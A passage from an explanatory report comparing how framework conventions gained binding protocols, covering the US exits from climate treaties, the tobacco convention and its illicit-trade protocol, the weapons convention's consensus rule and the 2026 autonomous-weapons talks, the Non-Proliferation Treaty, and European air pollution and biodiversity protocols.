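National courts have done more, because governments usually obey them. In the *Urgenda* case, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered a 25 per cent emissions cut by 2020 on human rights grounds. After Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that the country's climate law left too much of the burden to later generations, parliament raised the 2030 target from 55 to 65 per cent. Both rulings produced the specific, enforceable duty that the treaty lacks, but both came in countries with independent courts and governments already fairly committed to climate policy.

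### The American exits

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice and is now leaving the climate convention. The United Nations, the treaty depositary, gives the dates of the latest steps in two notices, *United States of America* (2025) and *United States of America* (2026).

| | Paris, first exit | Paris, second exit | UNFCCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice given | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 | 27 February 2026 |
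| Takes effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 | 27 February 2027 |
| Return | 19 February 2021 | None so far | None so far |

As of December 2026, the United States is outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention. The first US withdrawal from the agreement took almost all of President Trump's first term, because a country can give notice only three years after the agreement enters into force for it and must then wait another year. By 2025 the three years had passed, so the second withdrawal required only the one-year notice. When President Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave the convention, no other country had moved to do so, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate*.

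Removing the American targets adds only 0.06 to 0.07°C to the Tracker's projection for 2100. The government's reversal of domestic climate policy matters more for emissions, and the Paris Agreement would have allowed much of that reversal anyway because its targets are not binding. The exit ends the duty to submit plans and reports, but that duty was already weak in practice. The United States failed to submit its annual emissions inventory in April 2025, while it was still a party to both treaties, and faced no penalty.

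A state that leaves the climate treaties still has some legal duties. The International Court of Justice held that customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, requires all states to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state outside the treaties has to show that its policies meet that standard. But other states can't bring the United States before the Court for a binding ruling unless the United States consents.

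Leaving the convention may be harder to reverse than leaving Paris. Only a party to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so after February 2027 a future president would have to rejoin both. Some American lawyers argue that the Senate's 1992 approval of the convention still stands and would let a president return without a new vote. If they are wrong, rejoining the convention would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

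## Tobacco: duties in the convention itself, guidelines, and one protocol

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) is more detailed than its name suggests. The text that governments adopted in May 2003 already contained the main duties, including a three-year deadline for health warnings on cigarette packs and a five-year deadline for an advertising ban. Governments have since agreed on only one protocol, on illicit trade, and have developed the rest of the treaty through guidelines, which no government has to ratify.

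### From an academic proposal to a treaty

In 1993 the lawyer Allyn Taylor argued in a law journal that WHO should use its legal powers, which it had hardly used before, to improve health. Two years later she and Ruth Roemer, who taught health law at UCLA, gave WHO several options for tobacco control and recommended a framework convention followed by protocols. Taylor, Roemer and Lariviere recall in *Origins of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2005) that some WHO officials resisted the idea at first. Member states voted in 1996 to develop a treaty, but serious work began only after Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, became WHO's director-general in 1998.

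Article 19 of WHO's constitution lets its assembly of member states adopt a treaty on any matter within WHO's remit by a two-thirds vote. WHO has held this power since 1948 but has used it only twice, first for the tobacco convention and then for the Pandemic Agreement of 2025.

A working group began drafting in 1999, and formal negotiations ran from October 2000 to February 2003. Nearly every country accepted the draft at the end of the last round, and the main exceptions were the United States and Germany, according to the Canadian Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. Neither country blocked the convention when the assembly adopted it by consensus in May 2003. It entered into force in February 2005.

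### Why the duties went into the convention

Supporters had expected to leave more of the duties to later protocols. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* lists smuggling, advertising and the treatment of addiction as the subjects of the first three protocols. Negotiators instead put duties on all three subjects into the convention.

They could do so partly because governments did not need an expert panel to confirm that smoking kills, and already knew which measures worked. By 1999 the World Bank had reviewed the evidence on taxes, advertising bans and warnings, and many countries had tried them.

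Countries also had a stronger incentive to act on tobacco than on climate change. A country whose people smoke less keeps most of the benefit, in longer lives and lower medical costs, whatever its neighbours do. It may also collect more tax. Opposition came mainly from cigarette companies and the ministries that listened to them, much less from fear that other countries would free-ride.

Exceptions dealt with many of the remaining objections. Phrases such as "in accordance with national law" and "as appropriate" appear throughout the text. The convention also puts no limit on growing tobacco or making cigarettes, whereas the Montreal Protocol limits the production of CFCs. Brazil, a major grower, formally stated this interpretation when it ratified.

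### Which duties are firm and which are weak

The table ranks five duties, from firmest to weakest, in the text published by WHO (2003).

| Article | What a party has to do | Deadline | Main gap or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, packs | Require rotating health warnings over at least 30 per cent of the main surfaces, and prevent misleading labelling | Three years | Pictures are optional |
| 13, advertising | Ban all advertising, promotion and sponsorship | Five years | Restrictions are enough if the constitution rules out a full ban |
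| 8, smoke | Protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places | None | No standard for how much protection is enough |
| 5.3, industry influence | Protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests | None | No specific measures, and national law sets the limits |
| 6, tax | Report tax rates; the rest is a recommendation to use tax for health aims "as appropriate" | None | Each state keeps the right to set its own taxes |

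Article 11 sets the most exact duty. Warnings "should" cover at least half of the main surfaces of a pack, but must cover at least 30 per cent. A party whose packs carry text-only warnings over a third of the front and back has therefore met its duty on size.

Article 13 is broader and easier to escape. The United States, for example, could not ban all cigarette advertising without violating its constitution's protection of free speech. The EU declared that any member with constitutional constraints could also rely on Article 13's exception for them. Germany became a party in March 2005 and had five years to comply, but it allowed cigarette billboards until 2022. German politicians had often raised constitutional doubts about a ban, and the FCTC has no committee to rule on whether those doubts were justified. Arbitration between parties is optional, and few have accepted it in advance. Governments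 also write their own progress reports, which researchers have found are not always accurate, according to the news outlet The Examination.

The convention's wording is weakest on tax, although research consistently finds that raising prices reduces smoking more than any other single measure. Finance ministries did not want a health treaty to set their tax rates.

### Guidelines in place of amendments

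The parties have never amended the convention. An amendment takes effect only after two thirds of them have accepted it. An annex would be no quicker because it follows the same procedure, unlike annexes to the ozone convention. That left guidelines as the fast route, and Article 7 requires the COP to propose them for the main measures other than tax.

The COP adopted guidelines on smoke-free places in 2007, on packs, advertising and industry influence in 2008, and on tax in 2014. Many are much stricter than the articles they explain. Under the guidelines, only completely smoke-free indoor places provide the "protection" required by Article 8, whereas a government reading the article alone might claim that ventilated smoking rooms do too. Each party should achieve this smoke-free standard within five years. The COP also recommended warnings over more than half of the main surfaces of packs,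 and encouraged parties to consider plain packaging, which has no logos or brand colours and shows every brand name in the same type.

Guidelines can affect even governments that deny their legal force, as a dispute over tobacco industry influence shows. When the Czech Republic ratified the convention in 2012, it declared that guidelines did not directly create legal obligations and that Article 5.3 permitted necessary cooperation with the industry. Uruguay objected, quoting the guidelines on the "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. The Czech government replied by using the same guidelines to interpret its binding duty under Article 5.3. It cited a passage that allows contact where regulation strictly requires it, and said that "cooperation" meant only such contact. The declarations are recorded in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

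Guidelines also arguably carry some legal weight, because the general law of treaties requires a court interpreting a treaty to consider any later agreement between the parties about what it means. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach when it relied on climate conference decisions to interpret the Paris Agreement. The argument is stronger where guidelines explain a vague duty, such as protection from smoke, than where they add something new.

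### Smuggling got a protocol and advertising did not

At its first meeting, in 2006, the COP asked experts to outline two protocols, one on illicit trade and one on cross-border advertising. A year later it opened negotiations only on illicit trade and left cross-border advertising to the guidelines on Article 13. The COP added more detailed guidelines in 2024, covering online advertising and tobacco in films and other entertainment. The parties broke no duty by dropping the advertising protocol, because Article 13 required them only to "consider" one.

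Governments had a stronger motive to act on smuggling, which costs them tax revenue. They also need one another's help, since customs officers cannot trace a container of cigarettes without records from the countries it passed through. Each party already had a duty to ban advertising that originated on its own territory, so a protocol on advertising may have seemed to add little. But if a party neglects that duty, its neighbours can do little beyond banning the incoming advertising. They can't easily punish a publisher or a social media account based abroad, and guidelines don't give them the means to.

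The COP adopted the illicit trade protocol in Seoul in November 2012, after four years of negotiation. It entered into force on 25 September 2018, more than fifteen years after states adopted the convention. Under the protocol's rules, this happened ninety days after the fortieth ratification (UN Treaty Collection, *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*).

The protocol made the rules stricter. The convention requires parties only to consider a system for tracking cigarettes, but the protocol makes tracking compulsory within five years of its entry into force (European Commission, 2013). Parties must also license manufacturers, importers and exporters, and require companies to check their customers. Each pack carries a unique code linked to a record of where it was made and where it was meant to go. When officers seize a pack, the code helps them find where it left the legal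 trade.

The protocol has far fewer parties than the convention. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol To Eliminate Illicit Trade In Tobacco Products* listed 73 in the summer of 2026. China, South Korea and South Africa had signed but not ratified it. Belarus and the United Arab Emirates, both well-known sources of smuggled cigarettes, had neither signed nor ratified it. Only 46 of the 69 parties due to report in 2025 did so, according to the treaty secretariat (WHO FCTC, 2025).

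There is little sign yet that the protocol has reduced smuggling. Illicit trade makes up an estimated 11 per cent or so of the world tobacco market, according to LSW Life Science World's *UN treaty talks conclude with calls for cooperation* (2025), while researchers estimated the illicit share of the cigarette market at 11.6 per cent for 2007. Both figures are rough, and smuggling might have grown without the protocol. But the EU has been a party since the protocol took effect, and its auditors still found that fragmented enforcement was failing to stem the illegal trade, as Sassmannshausen reported in *EU Is Failing To Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade And Rising Health Risks* (2026).

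### Guidelines in the packaging disputes

In December 2012 Australia became the first country to require plain packaging. Its opponents challenged the law under trade and investment treaties.

Five countries complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and four of them pursued the case to a ruling: Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Indonesia. Of these four, only Honduras was a party to the FCTC. The four argued that the law restricted trade more than necessary and interfered unjustifiably with trademarks.

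Under WTO rules, a measure that follows a relevant international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Australia argued that the guidelines on Articles 11 and 13 were such a standard. The WTO panel rejected that argument in 2018 but still ruled for Australia. In its reasoning on trademarks, it cited the guidelines as evidence that Australia had acted in line with emerging international health policy. The Appellate Body upheld the outcome in 2020 and treated the guidelines as additional factual support for it.

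Companies can also sue a state directly under treaties that protect foreign investors. Philip Morris sued Australia this way over plain packaging and lost in 2015, because it had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company when the dispute was already foreseeable. The tribunal therefore never ruled on plain packaging itself.

In a second case, Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's rules requiring warnings over 80 per cent of the pack and limiting each brand to one version. The tribunal rejected all of the company's claims in 2016. It accepted that a small country could rely on the evidence gathered under the FCTC instead of conducting its own studies, which makes such rules much cheaper to defend. One arbitrator dissented on the one-version limit, which the guidelines had not recommended.

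These rulings treated the FCTC and its guidelines as evidence of what a reasonable government might do, but did not make the guidelines binding. This helps governments that want strict rules and fear lawsuits, but puts no pressure on governments that would rather do nothing. More than twenty countries have since adopted plain packaging.

### Who is bound, and what the parties decided in 2025

The convention had 183 parties in March 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. The United States signed in 2004, but no president has sent the treaty to the Senate. Argentina, Switzerland, Cuba, Haiti and Morocco have also signed without ratifying, and Indonesia never signed. The United States and Indonesia are among the world's five largest cigarette markets, and neither can join the illicit trade protocol without first joining the convention.

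Joining the convention does not guarantee that smoking will fall either. China ratified it in 2005, and people there smoke 44 per cent of the world's cigarettes, according to *Effects of global and domestic tobacco control policies on cigarette consumption* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). A state-owned company sells most of those cigarettes. The smoking rate among people under 25 in China rose from 10.7 per cent in 2005 to 13.1 per cent in 2015.

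The COP last met in Geneva in November 2025. WHO FCTC's *Decisions* (2025) lists fourteen decisions, ten of them on procedure or money. The other four covered legal liability, environmental harm, smoke-free UN premises and "forward-looking" measures that go beyond the treaty's requirements. The decision on forward-looking measures invited the parties to note an expert report and consider its options, according to ASH's *COP11 Synopsis* (2025). The environmental decision invited them to consider regulating the parts of tobacco products that become waste, such as plastic filters. The COP opened no negotiations on a new protocol.

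### Did the convention reduce smoking?

The share of adults who use tobacco fell from 33 per cent in 2000 to 19.5 per cent in 2024, according to WHO estimates quoted by the NCD Alliance, a network of health groups. Only 61 countries were on course to meet the goal of a 30 per cent reduction by 2025. Smoking was already declining before the convention, so researchers have tried to establish whether the convention made it fall faster.

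Gravely, Giovino and colleagues (2017), in *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention*, studied five measures that the treaty promotes: taxes, smoke-free places, pack warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting. For 126 countries, they compared the number of measures each government raised to WHO's highest standard between 2007 and 2014 with the change in the country's smoking rate between 2005 and 2015. The average rate fell from 24.7 to 22.2 per cent. Each extra measure was associated with a fall of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 points after adjusting for region, income and treaty membership. Public opinion may explain some of this association, since governments find it easier to pass strict rules where people are already turning against smoking.

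Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, tested whether the treaty sped up the decline in smoking. They used cigarette consumption data from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which account for over 95 per cent of the world's consumption. They first checked whether the yearly change in cigarettes smoked per adult shifted after 2003. Then they compared actual consumption after 2003 with predictions based on each country's economy, politics and tobacco industry. Neither method showed a faster decline worldwide. By 2013, adults in rich countries were smoking on average over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, but those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more.

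The second method could have missed a substantial effect. In 2008 actual consumption was 150 cigarettes per adult above the prediction, but only a gap of more than 364 would have fallen outside the 95 per cent range. World consumption was very roughly 1,000 cigarettes per adult a year, so the method might not have detected even a change of a third.

Both studies can be right, because strong policies may work without the treaty causing many governments to adopt them. Suppose the FCTC led one country in three to raise one more measure to the highest standard. If each such measure cut smoking by 0.94 points, the average smoking rate would fall by about 0.3 points from about 25 per cent, too little to distinguish from the world trend. Rising incomes in Asia were meanwhile making cigarettes affordable to more people. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that companies moved their marketing from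 rich countries to poorer ones with weaker rules. Geoffrey Fong, a co-author of the 2017 study, blamed industry influence for weak implementation, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, according to Cancer Research UK's *global smoking rates have fallen since introduction of international tobacco control strategy* (2017).

A later study, *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024), found a benefit from ratification. It measured trends from the year each country ratified and focused on smokers under 25. Across 170 countries, excluding China, it estimated 24 million fewer young smokers after ten years than the earlier trend implied, with a range of 0.4 to 47.6 million. Paraje and colleagues criticised Hoffman and colleagues for starting from 2003, when only five countries had ratified. But Hoffman and colleagues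 had also tested the year the treaty became binding on each country, and still found no effect. The newer study also uses partly modelled data, which can smooth away the changes in trend it was meant to detect. It found the largest improvement in the poorest countries and a slower decline in rich ones, roughly the reverse of the earlier result.

Tax made a large difference in the newer study. In the 23 countries where the tax share of the cigarette price rose by at least ten percentage points, the number of young smokers ended up 28 per cent below the earlier trend, compared with 12 per cent in the other countries. The convention barely requires such tax increases, so it is hard to credit the treaty with the extra fall.

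Few large countries stayed outside the convention, so researchers have little to compare its parties against. The United States has not ratified it, and smoking there fell from about 21 per cent of adults in 2005 to under 12 per cent in 2022. Indonesia also stayed out, and well over half of men there still smoke.

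## Weapons: protocols that need every state's agreement

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework convention on weapons that governments consider indiscriminate or needlessly cruel. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia and China. All of its bans and restrictions on weapons are in separate protocols, and the parties adopt a new protocol only if none of them objects. In November 2026, Russia and the United States used this rule to replace a proposal for binding rules on autonomous weapons with two more years of talks.

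### How the convention works

States adopted the first three protocols together with the convention, and any state that joins must accept at least two protocols. Parties therefore had some specific duties from the start, unlike parties to the ozone and climate conventions.

| Protocol | Adopted | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Bans weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect |
| II | 1980, amended 1996 | Restricts landmines and booby traps |
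| III | 1980 | Restricts incendiary weapons, especially near civilians |
| IV | 1995 | Bans lasers designed to blind people permanently |
| V | 2003 | Requires parties to clear unexploded munitions after a war |

The entry requirement is easy to meet because hardly any army had the weapons that Protocol I bans. The United States joined in 1995 by accepting Protocols I and II, but did not accept the limits on incendiary weapons until 2009. The convention has no inspectors.

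Under the CCW, parties adopt new protocols the same way the 1980 conference adopted the original ones, by consensus. A government that dislikes a proposed protocol can therefore stop every other party from adopting it, even though it could decline to ratify it instead. The CCW has no fallback vote like the Montreal Protocol's.

Even if each of the 128 parties had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection would be 72 per cent. In practice small states seldom want to block a text alone, so the rule mostly helps governments powerful enough to withstand the blame for doing so. Its defenders reply that those governments would not have joined without it, and that limits on a weapon achieve little if the armies that use it are outside the treaty.

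### Blinding lasers

In the 1980s, Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, began pressing for a ban on blinding lasers. The parties adopted one in October 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely.

Armies gave up little by accepting the ban. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. Armies mainly wanted lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, and the protocol allows both uses, even if they blind someone by accident. It bans only the use and transfer of blinding lasers, so states may still make and store them.

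The campaign had made deliberate blinding seem repugnant before any army depended on laser weapons designed for it. The United States had opposed a ban but dropped its objection in 1995, and the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that it was about to produce. A Chinese state company was already offering a blinding laser at arms fairs. The protocol therefore probably required more than states would have done anyway, but it is weak evidence that the same procedure can limit a weapon that armies badly want.

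### Landmines and cluster munitions

The parties amended Protocol II in 1996 to restrict anti-personnel mines, but did not ban them. The mines had to be detectable, and those outside fenced and guarded minefields had to destroy themselves after a set time. Parties could take up to nine years to comply with parts of these rules.

In October 1996, Canada, which wanted a full ban, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and left when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

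Talks on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that often lie unexploded until a civilian finds them, followed a similar course. When the CCW's 2006 review conference would not open negotiations on a ban, Norway began a separate process, and states signed the resulting treaty in Oslo in December 2008. The CCW parties then tried to agree on a weaker protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. The United States argued that this protocol would at least cover the countries with most of the world's stocks. About fifty states opposed it in 2011, many because it would have legitimised weapons they had just banned. This time the consensus rule protected the stricter treaty, because it let those states block the weaker protocol.

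Both treaties ban use, production, stockpiling and transfer, and set deadlines for destroying stocks and clearing land. Parties to the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million mines. By the end of 2023, parties to the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks. The mine ban also seems to have influenced some governments outside it. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

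But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined neither treaty. Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine, and the United States supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine from 2023.

Some members have also left. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they were leaving the mine ban, and their withdrawals took effect within about six months. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March of that year. Ukraine could not do the same with the mine ban, because that treaty keeps a state at war bound until the fighting ends. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for.

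These withdrawals suggest that the stigma was strongest where governments did not expect to need the weapon. Most parties have stayed and the destroyed stocks are gone, so the withdrawals don't show that the treaties failed. Unlike giving up a weapon that decides battles, giving up mines also protects a government's own people whatever its neighbours do, because mines do much of their harm in the country where they lie.

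### Autonomous weapons: what the experts agreed

CCW parties began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let governments draft rules for three years without deciding whether the result would be a treaty or advice.

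In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026 the number had grown to more than 70, 66 of them CCW parties, by the count of Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups.

The United States favours guidelines, arguing that international humanitarian law (the laws of war) already governs these weapons. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the US position had hardened over the previous six months and that Russia, India and Turkey supported it. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. However, it defines them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once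 they start, so the ban would cover almost no weapons that an army would want to buy.

The American argument is partly right, because the laws of war already forbid attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. But each army judges for itself whether a new system can make that distinction. Everyone else would have something to check if a rule required the system to behave predictably and people to be able to trace how it chose a target. The draft contained such rules in July 2026, but the experts removed them in the last hours of their final session.

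| Subject | Before the final session | Report adopted on 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable operation | Required | Removed |
| Human judgement and control | Required, with detailed measures | Still required, but without human review of targets chosen by AI |
| Design and development | Mentioned | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Mentioned | Removed |
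| Relevant law | All international law | Only the laws of war |

The left-hand column draws on the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) is the source for most of the changes. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post account of how they came about. According to anonymous sources, the United States and Russia each brought roughly ten legal experts to a closed meeting and rewrote the text over 15 hours, faster than smaller delegations could follow.

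Even the July draft had gaps. It did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, although the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon could reliably spare the wounded and those trying to surrender. It also no longer included a clause limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but an autonomous weapon that strikes after the bus has returned to ordinary service kills civilians.

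The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the parts to be "functionally integrated". The legal scholar Aurel Sari explains the difference in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), using the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The station was clearly not part of the weapon under the old wording, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording it might be, as might any sensor in a network that could help to find a target. The group's chair thought both versions meant the same, but Sari expects the question to return in any future negotiation.

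Governments also interpreted the report differently as soon as they had adopted it. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the group's work should not be the basis for a binding instrument.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. A proposal with a 2028 deadline had wider support. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

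*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but news reports describe the same outcome.

| Time | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
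| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Delegates did not know what a "framework protocol" would be, since the CCW is already a framework convention. The Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions allowing it to accept "negotiations" of any kind, so concessions on content could not secure its agreement.

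The final mandate runs until 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for more, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that negotiators considered it better than nothing and said the UN's disarmament process could still function. The mandate leaves a binding protocol possible, but Russia and the United States can each block one in 2028 as easily as they did in 2026, and neither has given reason to expect a change of mind.

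The majority could also have vetoed the weaker mandate, as opponents of the cluster munitions protocol vetoed that draft in 2011. By accepting it, they kept the military powers in the negotiations, but risked governments using the new talks as a reason not to start others. *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), a statement on the result by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calls for taking the issue elsewhere.

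One alternative is the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. A vote could produce a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way, but it could not make the states now blocking one join. Those states include two whose weapons matter most, whereas the blockers in 2013 were not the main arms producers.

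### The Non-Proliferation Treaty put inspections first

In the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty itself, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty set a deadline for the inspection agreements needed to check this. Original parties had to begin talks with the International Atomic Energy Agency within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and bring an agreement into force within another 18 months, so this second step was supposed to take two years. Many states missed the deadline, though most of them had little nuclear material to inspect.

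Inspections were also the hardest point to settle. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank. They added the text five months later, before any state signed.

The treaty still needed strengthening. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at undeclared sites. The Agency responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each state may decline it, and Iran has signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. American and Soviet protection of allies is also part of the reason.

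The treaty's disarmament duty did begin thin. All parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, must negotiate "in good faith", but the treaty sets no numbers or dates. The United States and Russia later made large cuts to their arsenals, mostly through treaties between themselves. The last of these expired in February 2026 without a successor in force, while the duties backed by inspections have lasted much better.

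This was due to the superpowers' interests as well as the drafting. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the treaty let them keep their own. A treaty on autonomous weapons would require the strongest military powers to limit themselves.

The CCW's slow timetable is a serious problem when a danger grows quickly. If the parties adopted a binding protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028, and it took two years and nine months to enter into force, as the one on blinding lasers did, it would first bind states in the second half of 2031, about seventeen years after the talks began. Armies will have bought and used such weapons for much of that time, and each purchase gives a government more to lose from a ban.

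If a risk could become severe within a few years, the first treaty should therefore contain the duties and inspections that states need for safety in the meantime. A rule allowing a large majority to add more would also help, but governments that insist on a veto in the CCW are unlikely to give it up in a new treaty. Willing states can move much faster on their own, as they did when they signed the mine ban fourteen months after Canada's invitation. They did this by leaving out the governments that objected, which helps little if those governments are the main source of the danger.

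## How often thin conventions lead to deep commitments

Nobody has a reliable count of how often thin conventions lead to deep commitments. Most of the best-known conventions gained binding protocols, but usually more slowly than the ozone convention did, and some of those protocols do little about the main cause of the problem they address. Villalobos and Maas, who favour a framework convention for AI, concede that many earlier ones were ineffective. Statistical studies suggest that enforcement and depth tend to go together, but it is hard to tell from them whether enforcement produces depth or willing states accept both.

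### How long protocols took

For each convention, the table lists the first protocol that set specific limits or duties, and for biodiversity it also lists a second. Both lags start on the date states adopted the convention.

| Problem (protocol) | Convention adopted | Protocol adopted | Protocol in force | Years to adoption | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (Montreal) | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
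| European air pollution (Helsinki) | November 1979 | July 1985 | September 1987 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Climate (Kyoto) | May 1992 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| Biodiversity (Cartagena) | May 1992 | January 2000 | September 2003 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| Biodiversity (Nagoya) | May 1992 | October 2010 | October 2014 | 18.4 | 22.4 |
| Tobacco (illicit trade) | May 2003 | November 2012 | September 2018 | 9.5 | 15.3 |
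| Pandemics | May 2025 | None | None | – | – |

The median wait for the first protocol on each problem was 5.7 years for adoption and 11.3 years for entry into force. The ozone protocol was the quickest on both measures, so it is a poor guide to the usual wait. The tobacco figures overstate the wait for specific duties, because the tobacco convention already contained several.

These treaties are also well known partly because protocols followed, so a list of famous conventions makes the approach look more successful than it is. Such a list leaves out cases like the 1994 UN convention on desertification, which still had no protocol thirty years later. At its conference in Riyadh in December 2024, African governments asked for a binding protocol on drought, but the parties could not agree on one.

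### European air pollution: eight protocols in twenty years

In the 1970s, sulphur from power stations in Britain, Germany and elsewhere fell as acid rain on Scandinavia and killed fish in its lakes. Norway and Sweden wanted binding cuts, but Britain and West Germany refused. The 1979 convention on long-range air pollution, which governments on both sides of the Cold War signed, therefore asked parties only to "endeavour to limit" pollution and to reduce it gradually as far as possible.

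The convention gave its member countries a shared monitoring network. Its stations and computer models estimate how much of each country's pollution lands in every other country. The first protocol, in 1984, only paid for this network.

West Germany went from opposing sulphur cuts to supporting them in 1982, after reports that its own forests were dying. Three years later, states adopted the Helsinki Protocol, which required each party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join. The parties together cut their emissions by more than half. But in 2005 the political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova adjusted for which countries had chosen to ratify, and found that the protocol itself had no discernible effect. The countries that joined were mostly those that were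 going to cut sulphur anyway.

Under the second sulphur protocol, in 1994, each country took its own target. Scientists had estimated critical loads, meaning how much acid an ecosystem can absorb without lasting damage. Governments used these estimates and a shared model to work out where cuts would do the most good for the money. Britain, which had refused a 30 per cent cut in 1985, accepted one of 80 per cent by 2010. By 1994 its newly privatised power companies were switching from coal to gas, and European law had limited emissions from its large power stations since 1988. A 1999 protocol added national ceilings for four pollutants.

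Air pollution is probably the best example of a thin convention gaining binding obligations step by step. It is less clear how much the later protocols reduced emissions, because cheap gas, European law and the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc were reducing them at the same time.

### Biodiversity: protocols beside the main problem

The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity aims to conserve species and habitats, promote their sustainable use, and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. Its two main protocols deal with narrower matters.

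The Cartagena Protocol covers living genetically modified organisms. An exporter of modified seeds must obtain the importing government's consent before the first shipment. A group of crop-exporting countries, including the United States and Canada, blocked a deal in 1999 and later secured lighter rules for modified grain meant for food or animal feed. Brazil joined the protocol, but the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia did not. Exporters in those four countries must still follow the import laws of member countries.

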